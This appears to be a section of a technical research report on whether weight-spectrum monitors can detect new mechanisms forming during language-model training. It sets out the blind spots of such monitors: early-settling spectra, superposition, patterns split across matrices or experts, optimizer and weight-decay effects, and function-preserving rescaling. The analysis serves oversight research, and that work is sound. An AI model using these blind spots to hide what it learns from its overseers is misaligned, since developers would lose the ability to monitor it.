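Abilities that appear late in training may also be harder to detect from weight spectra, because the shape of a language model's spectrum seems to settle long before training ends. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Meta's LLaMA, with between 124 million and 2 billion parameters. They divided each singular value by the sum of all the singular values in its matrix, which removes the effect of overall growth, and measured how much the resulting list changed from step to step.

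In the smallest GPT-2, this change peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001 and stayed low as the loss began its long, slow decline. The other three models showed the same pattern. Meanwhile, the individual weights were still far from their final values.

Part of the explanation is that the weights grow. If a matrix becomes ten times larger and its updates stay the same size, each update changes it by a tenth as much relative to its size. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer.

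They also derived a limit on how fast the loss can fall once the spectrum has settled. The proof assumes that the model already ranks the correct answer first for every example, which is never true of a language model in pretraining. So a monitor can't use the limit to rule out an ability that arrives late with hardly any change in the spectrum.

There is no universal level of variation at which a spectrum counts as settled. The variation was about a tenth as large with the optimizer Muon as with Adam, another widely used optimizer, and the loss was lower with Muon. Weight decay raised the variation but also lowered the final loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a settled spectrum as a sign that a model has entered the slow phase, not as a measure of how good the model is.

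### What this means for late abilities

Some properties of a model do appear late in training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied checkpoints of the language model CrystalCoder, each after a little fine-tuning, and tried to make the model's answers angrier by adding a fixed vector to its activations. This had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect increased sharply. The model could already express anger when asked before it could be steered this way. The vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust took even longer to have an effect.

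She and colleagues did not compute singular values, so nobody can tell from their results whether the weights would have given a warning. If CrystalCoder's spectra settled as early as GPT-2's, any warning would have been a small change in a nearly constant curve.

The change in the spectrum could be very small. The earlier random matrix, which has 768 rows and columns and a noise bulk ending at 2, has singular values that add up to about 650. If training strengthened one direction so that its singular value rose from 1 to 3 over 1,000 steps, that direction would become an obvious outlier. But the rise would add only about 0.000003 per step to the normalised list, roughly a thirtieth of the variation that Zhang and colleagues saw after the spectrum had settled. A monitor tracking total variation would therefore miss the change, while one tracking the largest singular value would detect it.

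Zhang and colleagues' other measure, the cosine similarity between the current spectrum and the final one, is no more sensitive. A similarity of 1 means that the two have exactly the same shape, and in this example the spectra before and after the change still score 0.999. Even very different spectra score highly, because singular values are never negative and both spectra are sorted from largest to smallest. A large random square matrix scores 0.85 against a matrix whose singular values are all equal.

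Learning can continue after a spectrum has settled, and a single direction can even still be growing. Since the weights of these models kept changing, most of the remaining change must have been in the directions, which singular values don't measure.

Checkpoint differences and the query-key products of single heads are better suited to this stage of training, because both can change while the spectra of the full matrices look stable. But as training continues, a new mechanism becomes harder to detect because ordinary updates are adjusting more existing ones.

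## What do superposition, distributed mechanisms and scale hide?

A new mechanism can be hard to find in the singular values even once it works, because it may share its directions with older mechanisms, be spread over many matrices, or be a tiny part of a very large model.

### Features that share directions

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word names a country", that a network represents as a direction in its vectors. Networks appear to store more features than their vectors have entries by letting the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues list this idea, called superposition, among the core hypotheses of research on network internals.

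Suppose a matrix maps each of n features to an arrow of length 1 in a plane. The matrix has only two singular values, however large n is. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is n. If there are three or more arrows, spread evenly around the circle, no direction in the plane is favoured, so the two values are equal and each is √(n/2).

With five features, both singular values are 1.58, and with six they are 1.73. In both cases, the stable rank and effective rank are 2 and each singular value is half of the total, so the sixth feature doesn't change the normalised spectrum. It does increase the singular values by 10%, but ordinary weight growth has the same effect, and weight decay could cancel it. The increase is even smaller in more dimensions. If 3,072 features are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, all the singular values are 2, and one more feature raises each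 of them by 0.016%.

Uneven overlaps do change the spectrum, but in a misleading way. For example, if two features of strength 1 have perpendicular input directions and output directions 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), the singular values are √1.5 and √0.5, or about 1.22 and 0.71. The larger value corresponds to the sum of the two input directions and the smaller to their difference, so neither singular direction matches either feature.

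With random noise added, the usual detection threshold is 1. If the two features each have strength 1.3, either would be visible alone, but together they produce patterns of strength 1.59 and 0.92, so only one outlier appears. If they each have strength 0.9, neither would be visible alone, but together they produce one pattern just above the threshold, at 1.10. Overlap can therefore reveal features as well as hide them, and the number of outliers is a poor guide to the number of features.

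In the extreme case, several mechanisms share exactly the same output direction. Two patterns of strength 1 that respond to perpendicular inputs and write to the same output add up to a single pattern of strength 1.41. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical network that fits 64 small circuits into layers only 21 units wide, with groups of eight circuits merging into one rank-one pattern. A monitor that counted singular values would count each group as one circuit.

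### New functions with the same spectrum

A matrix's function can change while its singular values stay the same, as in the earlier example where they stayed at 3 and 1. Any rotation of the outputs has this effect, because it changes what later components receive but not how far the matrix stretches each input.

The spectrum of a matrix, meaning its singular values, leaves out most of what the matrix contains. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, and the rest of the information is in its singular vectors.

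*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can learn by changing only the directions (singular vectors) of its weight matrices. Its method, POET, keeps a random matrix W₀ fixed and learns two orthogonal matrices, R and P, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. The weight matrix is RW₀P, which always has the same singular values as W₀. In one matrix of a LLaMA model, the singular values changed clearly under the optimizer AdamW and almost imperceptibly under POET, where the small changes came from numerical error.

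The method also works at larger scale. *POET-X* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made it efficient enough to pretrain models with billions of weights on one H100, and reports consistently better performance than with AdamW. An alarm based on the singular values of single matrices would have missed every capability these models learned.

These results show that learning doesn't require a change in the spectrum. But POET is an unusual way to train, and ordinary training does change singular values, so the results don't show how often a mechanism forms in an ordinary run without such a change. The spectra of GPT-2 and LLaMA settle early, which suggests that this could be common late in training.

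A summary of the directions can also stop changing during training. Qiu and colleagues tracked how far the learned matrix R turned a fixed random vector. The cosine between the original and turned vectors fell from 1 to between 0.6 and 0.65, an angle of about 50 degrees, and stayed in that range while the model kept improving at an almost constant rate.

As in the earlier example, the difference between two checkpoints does reveal a rotation.

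### Patterns split across matrices

Suppose training builds a pattern with a total strength of 3 but divides it evenly over k matrices, so that the squared strengths add up to 9. Each matrix then contains a pattern of strength 3/√k. If the noise in each is the same as before, with a bulk that ends at 2 and a threshold of 1, the result is as follows:

| Matrices | Strength in each | Largest singular value in each | Visible? |
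|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.17 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | At the threshold |
| 16 | 0.75 | 2 | No |

The divided pattern can work at least as well as the undivided one. If all 16 matrices read the same input and write to the same output direction, their effects add up to 12, four times the effect of the undivided pattern. Four matrices could match the undivided pattern's effect of 3 with a strength of only 0.75 each, which is already invisible. Weight decay favours this arrangement because it penalises squared weights, which add up to 9 when one matrix produces the whole effect and 2.25 when four share it.

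A monitor can recover some divided patterns by pooling matrices. *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?* (2025) compares two ways to do this for noisy matrices that share a direction. The first stacks the matrices into one tall matrix and computes its singular values. The second finds the leading directions of each matrix separately and then combines them. The second method fails when the pattern is below the threshold in every matrix, because the leading directions are then unrelated to the pattern.

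Stacking the matrices can still reveal the pattern if all its parts respond to the same input direction, because they regain their full strength of 3 in the stack. Stacking also adds noise, which raises the threshold to the fourth root of k for k square matrices. With 16 matrices the threshold is 2, so the pattern is visible again. The bulk of the stacked matrix ends at 5, the pattern produces a singular value of 5.27, and the squared overlap with the true input direction is 0.72. Stacking raises the limit in this example from 9 matrices to 81. If the parts write to the same output direction, the monitor can place the matrices side by side instead.

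Pooling can hide a pattern that is present in only one matrix. A pattern of strength 1.5 in one of the 16 matrices is visible when that matrix is examined alone, but it falls below the stack's threshold of 2. Stacking all 95,000 matrices assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise the threshold to about 17.6. A monitor therefore has to check single matrices as well as groups, and to choose the groups sensibly. The heads of one layer are a natural group because they all take the same vectors as input, and many programs already store their query matrices as a single stack.

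There is good evidence that some mechanisms spread over heads in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues broke the weights of a four-layer language model into small parts and examined one layer closely. Every query and key part in that layer spanned more than one head. One query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens. Both were strongest in the layer's main previous-token head but had substantial weight in other heads. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them.

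Attending to the previous token is also the first of two steps in an induction circuit, so a composition score computed for one pair of heads at a time could miss much of the link between the steps.

### The same ability in different heads

Even a mechanism confined to a few heads can be in different places in different runs. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter story model six times, changing only the random seed, and all six models learned to recall the code word. In one run (A below), the activation signal identified four heads in the first of the eight layers. In each of the other five, it identified four to six heads in the last three layers, which only partly overlapped between runs.

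Xu then removed the heads found in one run from the model trained in another. The accuracies below are from step 4,000 of run A and step 2,000 of run B.

| Heads removed | Accuracy in run A | Accuracy in run B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| Four first-layer heads found in run A | 15% | 25% |
| Four late heads found in run B | 84% | 27% |

Run A did not need the late heads, while run B used both the late heads and the first-layer heads. In run B the signal picked out only the late heads, although the first-layer heads mattered just as much, so it made the two models look more different than they were. A signal that finds part of a mechanism could be enough for an alarm, but it would mislead anyone trying to locate the whole mechanism.

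Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation more broadly. They trained 26 small architectures from scratch, using 50 random seeds for the models with two to eight layers and five for the 12-layer models. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another model, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning an exact match.

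In an eight-layer model, the average stability score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Scores were lower on longer prompts. Allowing matches with heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly, so the heads had not simply moved to a different layer.

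Heads in the deeper models were also considerably more stable when trained with AdamW than with Adam, with almost no change in prediction quality. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, and Bali and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled weight growth is part of the cause.

The vectors passed from layer to layer were more consistent between runs than the heads that contribute to them. But the measure used for this comparison ignores rotation, so two models can score highly even if they represent the same features along entirely different directions. A developer therefore can't use a direction that signalled a mechanism in one run to look for that mechanism in a run with a new seed. Tables expressed in tokens, like those used to test heads for copying, avoid this problem because the tokens are the same in every run.

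The overall course of training varies much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) studied ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models of every size began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, and accuracy was generally similar across seeds. The only clear outliers were two runs of the largest model, both with sudden spikes in loss. Agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

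van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to divide training into phases, and found early signs of instability in the unusual runs. This is encouraging for data-free monitoring of a run's general health. A broad statistic can transfer between seeds even if the heads responsible for an ability do not. An alarm for a particular mechanism has to apply the same test to every head, which means many more chances of a false alarm.

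### Larger models

A pattern of fixed strength can be as easy to detect in a large matrix as in a small one. As the matrix grows, the pattern makes up a smaller share of the sum of the squared entries, but the share needed for detection falls at the same rate.

For an update window covering the whole model, the outcome depends on how many weights a new mechanism uses. Suppose each weight changes at random by a typical amount ν in each update, while the h weights of a growing mechanism also drift consistently by an amount d. Over ten updates, the drift produces a pattern of strength d√(10h). The threshold from Xu's noise model is ν(9p)^(1/4), where p is the number of weights in the model. Setting the two equal gives the smallest drift that is visible:

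d/ν = (9p)^(1/4) / √(10h)

For comparison with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 6.3 million of them in each attention head.

| Model | Weights in the mechanism | Smallest visible drift, relative to random movement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 197,000 (one head) | 13% |
| GPT-3 | 6.3 million (one head) | 14% |
| GPT-3 | 197,000 | 80% |

A mechanism that takes up a whole head is about as easy to detect in the large model as in the small one, because heads grow with the model, but a mechanism that needs the same number of weights in both is much harder to detect in the large one. The percentages are optimistic because they assume that the noise is equally strong in every weight, which Xu's measurements contradict. The comparison between the rows should be more reliable.

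The available evidence suggests that circuits keep about the same number of heads as models grow. Xu found circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models ranging from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of specialised heads increased, from 28 of 144 (19%) in a GPT-2-sized model to 65 of 384 (17%) in Pythia-410M. At a billion active parameters, a related measure of specialisation ranged from 5% to 27% of heads, so the proportion is not fixed. Larger models still probably contain many more mechanisms, each accounting for a smaller part of the whole.

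Many of these mechanisms may form at the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier research on Pythia in which several kinds of head appeared between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000. They included induction heads, heads that continue sequences such as days of the week, and heads that suppress unwanted copying. An update window of ten differences between Pythia's later checkpoints is long enough for all of these heads to form within it.

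Sudden changes in separate skills can also add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose a model learns 4,000 small skills at random points over 100,000 steps, and each lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats in a single jump. A typical interval of 1,000 steps contains about 40 jumps, give or take six, so the loss falls by about 0.020 nats, give or take 0.003. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw in single skills, at different steps for different seeds, are consistent with this example. They show that a smooth average is no evidence that individual skills develop smoothly, though they don't prove that the whole loss is made up of such jumps.

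Skills that develop at the same time act as noise for one another in the weights. Suppose the difference between two checkpoints of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix consists entirely of 16,384 learned patterns, each with strength 0.1 and in an unrelated direction. Together they look much like random noise, and a pattern would need a strength above about 0.2 to stand out from it. A monitor would therefore find nothing unusual in the shape of the difference's spectrum.

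Mixture-of-experts models can also divide a mechanism among their experts. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them. If training spread a pattern of total strength 3 evenly over all 64, each expert's part would have strength 0.375, far below the threshold for a single matrix. Stacking the experts' matrices would make the pattern barely detectable, since the threshold for 64 stacked matrices is 2.83. A skill confined to one expert would be no harder to detect than one in an ordinary matrix, and might be easier if that expert learned few other skills.

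Attention heads are outside the experts, so this problem mainly affects the MLPs. Xu found that removing four heads from OLMoE eliminated all the measured induction ability, much as in models without experts.

### What directions and decompositions can recover

The weights still contain much of what the singular values leave out. Singular vectors, for example, record rotations and can be computed without data. But they are unreliable when two singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) stretches most along the first axis. Changing three of its entries by 0.01 gives the matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), which stretches most along the diagonal. This 45-degree turn in the leading direction could trigger a false alarm. A monitor can reduce this risk by tracking groups of directions with similar singular values instead of single directions.

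The products of an attention head's matrices can also be computed without data, and they show changes in how two matrices fit together. They could reveal some of the learning in a model trained with POET.

Neither approach separates features in superposition. Researchers have developed parameter decomposition to do this, by writing a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts that may outnumber its rows and columns. But the same matrix has many such decompositions. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of two rank-one parts of strength 1, one along each axis. It is also the sum of three rank-one parts of strength 2/3, along directions 120 degrees apart. The four entries therefore don't determine whether the network uses two features or three.

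The main methods settle this question by running the model, so none of them is data-free. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes three early ones. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) keeps the parts that contribute most to the output on each example. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) trains a separate function to predict which parts matter. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) looks for directions that reconstruct the gradients on individual examples. APD needed a lot of memory because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller, rank-one parts to solve this.

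The four-layer model with distributed attention comes from work on VPD, the successor to SPD. For each token, VPD estimates the importance of each part from 0 to 1. It then weakens the unimportant parts in various combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and adjusts the decomposition until the output changes little. Testing these combinations is stricter than only removing all the unimportant parts together, because two parts could cancel each other out and seem unnecessary when removed as a pair. Further penalties favour using few parts at a time.

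Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on 24 matrices of a model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. When they gave it more parts, the number it used stayed about the same. This is promising for monitoring, because a rise in the count between checkpoints would be more likely to reflect a change in the model than a choice of settings.

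The decomposition was far from complete. With only the important parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output also went badly wrong when the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, although the researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that weights alone don't specify which of their parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses, so finding those parts also requires data. Their method, ASPD, links each part of a matrix to a feature in the model's activations. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, and compared it with VPD.

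In one of their tests, a language model saw four examples that activated a part and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. When the parts came from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, the language model was right 62% of the time for ASPD's parts and 20% of the time for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD's success on a small model therefore may not carry over to larger ones.

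ASPD also takes a lot of compute. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens. By the earlier estimates, computing all the singular values of an ordinary model with 4,096-wide matrices takes about as much GPU time as running it on 330,000 tokens. Decomposing just one matrix of one checkpoint with ASPD would take thousands of times more GPU time.

A developer could avoid repeating this work at every checkpoint by decomposing the model once and then tracking the known parts. If a part reads direction v and writes direction u, its strength in a later weight matrix W is approximately uᵀWv, which can be computed without data. The developer could then watch an existing mechanism grow, even while it is still hidden in the bulk of the spectrum.

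New mechanisms would have to appear in the change that the known parts don't explain. In the four-layer model, VPD found an average of about 415 active parts per matrix, and the smallest of these matrices has 590,000 entries. The known parts therefore cover very few of the ways a matrix can change, and a new pattern would probably fall outside them. Ordinary drift would too, so a monitor would still have to tell the two apart.

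## How much of a spectral change comes from the optimizer?

Much of the ordinary drift in a spectrum comes from the optimizer, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and batch size. These can change the spectrum as much as learning does, so a fall in effective rank alone doesn't show that a new ability has formed.

### One update under three optimizers

Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). It has a singular value of 8 in the direction (1, 1) and 2 in the direction (1, −1). Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, set out the rules by which different optimizers turn a gradient into an update. Leaving out the learning rate, the minus sign and the averaging over recent steps, the results are:

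| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5, 3) and (3, 5) | 8, 2 | 1.06 |
| AdamW | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses the gradient as it is. AdamW divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's size, which on the first step leaves only the signs. Here that removes the weaker direction. Muon keeps both directions and sets their singular values to 1.

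AdamW doesn't always narrow the update. A gradient with rows (8, 0) and (0, 2) has the same singular values, but AdamW turns it into rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), just as Muon does. Because AdamW treats each entry separately, the result depends on how the gradient's directions line up with individual weights.

Muon approximates this step with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, so most singular values end up between about 0.7 and 1.3. Muon trains only the matrices inside the layers. Adam or AdamW usually trains the rest, including the token embeddings, so one model can contain spectra shaped by two optimizers.

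The spectrum of a single Muon update therefore contains almost no information about what the model is learning. The spectrum of the difference between two distant checkpoints is more useful. Suppose one direction appears with the same sign in 1,000 successive updates, while the rest of each update is random. The steady direction adds up to a singular value of 1,000, while the random part produces singular values of at most about 63. The real gap would be smaller, because Muon averages gradients over recent steps and neighbouring updates resemble each other.

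### Weight spectra under Muon and Adam

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 15.29 billion weights, 2.24 billion of them active, on 1.2 trillion tokens, once with Muon and once with AdamW. They computed the entropy of the squared singular values, which is higher for a flatter spectrum. The entropy was higher under Muon at every checkpoint in all six groups of matrices they tracked. At the end of training, it was higher in more than 90% of individual matrices.

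The model trained with Muon scored 60.4 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and the one trained with AdamW scored 60.2. The Muon model was clearly better at programming, scoring 37.2 on the HumanEval test against 29.3. Models with very different spectra can evidently still be similar in some abilities.

Models usually learn faster with Muon, so differences between optimizers at the same step may partly reflect how much each model has learned. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reduced this problem by tuning two 561-million-parameter models to reach similar benchmark scores after about 11 billion tokens. The average stable rank of the query, key and value matrices was still notably higher under Muon during training.

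Two experiments changed only the singular values of the optimizer's update. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens. AdamW greatly reduced the effective rank of the weights, but Muon did not. When they set only the largest singular values of each update to 1 and left the others tiny, effective rank fell even further than under AdamW. *Muon^p* (2026) raises the update's singular values to a power p instead of setting them all to 1, which made effective rank fall much more sharply than under Muon.

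The size of the effect depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* by Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), which an AI system wrote and the researchers checked, found that stable rank collapsed under AdamW in a small language model but not in a small image classifier. Muon preserved it in both. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable and effective ranks under Muon in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes.

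### Does Muon make a new mechanism easier to see?

Muon gives rare training text more influence on the weights than Adam does, which might help a monitor detect mechanisms that only rare text requires. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Both optimizers did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and much more accurately.

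Their theory explains why. Suppose a model must learn 100 facts, and 20 of them make up 80% of the data. Each common fact then appears 16 times as often as each rare one, and its direction in the first gradient is about 16 times as strong. SGD moves the weights in that proportion, while Muon moves them almost equally for every fact. Adam can behave like either, depending on how the facts' vectors overlap.

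The weak directions contain useful information. Goyal and Ramkumar raised all but the few largest singular values to 1, which changed only about 13% of the update by squared size, and the final loss was 3.309, close to Muon's 3.280. Raising only the larger values gave a final loss of 3.425, even when those values made up 96% of the squared size. A monitor that follows only the leading directions could therefore miss much of what a model learns.

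However, each direction stands out less when they all grow equally. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, trained the product of two small matrices to match a target with singular values of 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Ordinary gradient descent learned the largest first, so it stood out for a while. With Muon-style updates, all five grew at nearly the same rate. When the weakest reached 0.7, the others were also close to 0.7, so their sizes did not show which direction was most important. They saw similarly even growth when they fine-tuned two language models through added low-rank matrices.

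Muon also amplifies noise along with weak signals. For example, if the gradient has rows (8, 0) and (0, 2), adding noise with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns Muon's update by 11 degrees. If the gradient is ten times weaker, the same noise turns the update by 63 degrees. Beneventano and colleagues derive the general rule that small singular values in the gradient make the update more sensitive to the choice of training batch.

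Muon's spectra provide a steadier baseline than Adam's. Wang and colleagues trained with ten random seeds and found that the spectra barely differed between seeds under Muon, while Adam's differed between seeds and fluctuated during training. An alarm that triggers when spectra depart from their normal course could therefore use a tighter threshold with Muon, but one that triggers when a single direction dominates would probably do worse. None of these experiments tracked a named mechanism under both optimizers, so the net effect on lead time is unknown.

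Wang and colleagues found that Muon made the query and key spectra flatter too, but using it only for those matrices lowered the final loss from 3.924 to just 3.893, compared with 3.565 when Muon trained all the attention and MLP matrices. A monitor would have registered a clear difference in the query and key spectra even though the benefit was very small.

### How weight decay lowers rank

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1. This shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so the decay step itself doesn't change stable or effective rank. Rank falls because training keeps strengthening some directions and not others.

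In their main run, Liu and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00042 and a weight decay of 0.1. At those settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.0042% per step, so a singular value that training no longer reinforces halves in about 16,500 steps. The earlier matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. If training maintains the large one while the others halve, the stable rank falls from 2 to 1.25 and the effective rank from 89 to 73, even though the model has learned nothing new.

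Weight decay acts more selectively on the products of an attention head's matrices than on a single matrix. If a direction has strength a in the query matrix and b in the key matrix, its strength in the product is s = ab. For a given s, the decay penalty, ½(a² + b²), is lowest when a and b are equal, and it then equals s. In a single matrix, the penalty is ½s², so its pull toward zero fades as s shrinks. The pull on the product doesn't fade, so a direction survives only if the data reinforce it strongly enough.

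Andriianov and colleagues note that weight decay favours low-rank products of weight matrices. The result is exact when the penalty is part of the loss, but only a guide for AdamW, which applies decay separately. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found lower-rank attention matrices with stronger decay in models of about a billion parameters. Decay may make early warning harder by suppressing the first traces of a mechanism until the rest of it makes them useful.

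Andriianov and colleagues' own method, spectral weight decay, published in October 2026, targets weak directions in every matrix. It subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value instead of a fixed percentage. With singular values of 10 and 1, ordinary decay of 10% leaves 9 and 0.9, while subtracting 0.1 leaves 9.9 and 0.9. The weak direction loses 10% either way, but the strong one loses only 1% instead of 10%.

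This change cut the mean effective rank of their 257-million-parameter model by 54% (a factor of 2.17), while validation loss rose by 1.10%. The fall in rank is almost as large as the 60% fall that accompanied grokking in Mehendale and Chopra's networks. A monitor that treated low rank as a sign of new structure would have rated the slightly worse model as more advanced. Andriianov and colleagues compared overall loss rather than individual abilities, so some abilities may have changed more than the 1.10% rise suggests.

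### Warm-up, learning-rate decay and batch size

The settings above may stay fixed for a whole run, but developers change the learning rate and batch size on a schedule, which can make an update window misleading. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised the learning rate steadily from zero over the first 2,000 steps, a phase called warm-up. If a monitor saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, the average learning rates in the ten intervals would be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 and so on up to 19. If the ten differences are perpendicular, with lengths in the same ratio, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values is 3, between the ninth and the tenth, so k* is 9 solely because of the schedule.

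Later changes can be more abrupt. Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate of a small GPT-2 by a factor of ten at steps 10,200 and 15,300. The step-to-step variation in its normalised spectra dropped immediately after each cut.

Dividing the variation by the learning rate removes the rate's direct effect, but changing the rate also changes the gradients. When Goyal and Ramkumar lowered the learning rate over the last 600 of 1,530 steps, the gradient's effective rank rose under every optimizer. Its largest singular values shrank while the rest stayed about the same. They explain this by picturing a river valley, where a high learning rate makes the weights bounce between steep walls. As the rate falls, the bouncing stops and the gentle slope along the valley floor accounts for more of the gradient.

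A developer can't ignore alarms while the learning rate is falling, because the model may really be improving. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) describes runs in which the loss stays fairly high at a constant learning rate and drops sharply once the rate starts to fall. New abilities could well appear at the same time.

Batch size affects how visible a pattern is. Doubling the batch cuts the random part of the gradient by a factor of 1.41. If batch noise makes up the bulk of a checkpoint difference, a pattern at 80% of the detection threshold would rise to 113% and appear as a new outlier, even if it grows no faster per step.

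Liu and colleagues doubled the batch size after 200 billion tokens. At 5.2 trillion tokens, they raised the learning rate from 0.000042 to 0.0001 within 100 steps and switched to their best data, which focused on mathematics, code and reasoning. A spectral change at that point could come from the learning rate, the data or a new ability, much like the change in Xu's GPT-2 run.

### Changes that leave the function alone

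Some changes in the weights don't affect what a model computes. If training doubles a head's query matrix and halves its key matrix, their product stays the same, and so does the head's attention. The scaling can also differ between the head's dimensions. If both matrices are the 2×2 identity, multiplying the first dimension by 4 in the query matrix and by ¼ in the key matrix lowers the stable rank of each from 2 to 1.06 but leaves their product unchanged. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, the two coordinates of each rotating pair need the same factor for attention to stay the same.

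Weight decay can cause slow changes of this kind. If the squared entries of each matrix sum to 1, doubling one matrix and halving the other raises the combined total from 2 to 4.25. Weight decay penalizes this total, so it would pull the matrices back toward balance, changing both without affecting attention.

Doubling a matrix is also harmless when its output goes straight into a normalisation layer, because the layer rescales vectors to a standard length. Some models normalise each head's queries like this. The table below shows which signals stay the same under each change, and its last column refers to a query matrix in one of these models.

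| Signal | Query doubled, key halved | Opposite scaling of one dimension | Query doubled before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value of the query matrix | Changes | Can change | Changes |
| Stable or effective rank of the query matrix | Same | Can change | Same |
| Difference between two query checkpoints | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Stable or effective rank of the query-key product | Same | Same | Same |
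| Difference between two query-key products | Same | Same | Changes |

Dividing each product by its overall size before taking the difference fixes the last entry. Many normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and training can move scale between these factors and the next matrix. A monitor can multiply the factors into that matrix before computing its spectrum, which takes one multiplication per weight.

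Update windows have the same weakness as differences between single matrices, because they treat every movement of the weights as real change.

### Correcting for the recipe

Head products are the remedy that takes the least compute. Each product takes 14 million operations, so computing both for all 144 heads of GPT-2 takes about 4 billion, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second. The products remove harmless rescaling within the heads, but Muon and weight decay still affect them, and they don't cover the MLPs.

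A developer can also remove the direct effect of weight decay from a checkpoint difference. AdamW and the version of Muon with weight decay multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. Let ρ be the product of these factors over all the steps between two checkpoints. The corrected difference is

R = W_later − ρW_earlier

Over 1,000 steps at Liu and colleagues' peak settings, ρ is 0.959. A direction that receives no updates therefore falls from 1 to 0.959, and its corrected change is exactly zero. Dividing R by the sum of the learning rates then makes windows from different parts of the schedule easier to compare. These calculations take only a few operations per weight, but anyone outside the company would need the exact schedule.

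This correction doesn't remove indirect effects, such as the changing gradients that Goyal and Ramkumar saw. A developer could also fit a smooth curve to recent checkpoints and subtract it, but if a mechanism grew steadily over those checkpoints, the subtraction would remove the signal the monitor is meant to detect.

A matched reference run handles indirect effects better. It uses the same recipe, but on data from which the model can't learn the ability in question. Xu's grokking controls weren't matched because they had no weight decay. A second run with a new seed isn't enough either, because the ability may form there too, and subtracting one run from the other could then cancel the signal. If nobody has foreseen the ability, a developer wouldn't know what to leave out of the data.

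Reference runs also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues' AdamW run took roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations, or about 11,000 GPU-hours at the 400 trillion operations per second assumed earlier. It used only 21% as many tokens as their final 5.7-trillion-token run. A full-length reference run would have doubled the compute used for training.

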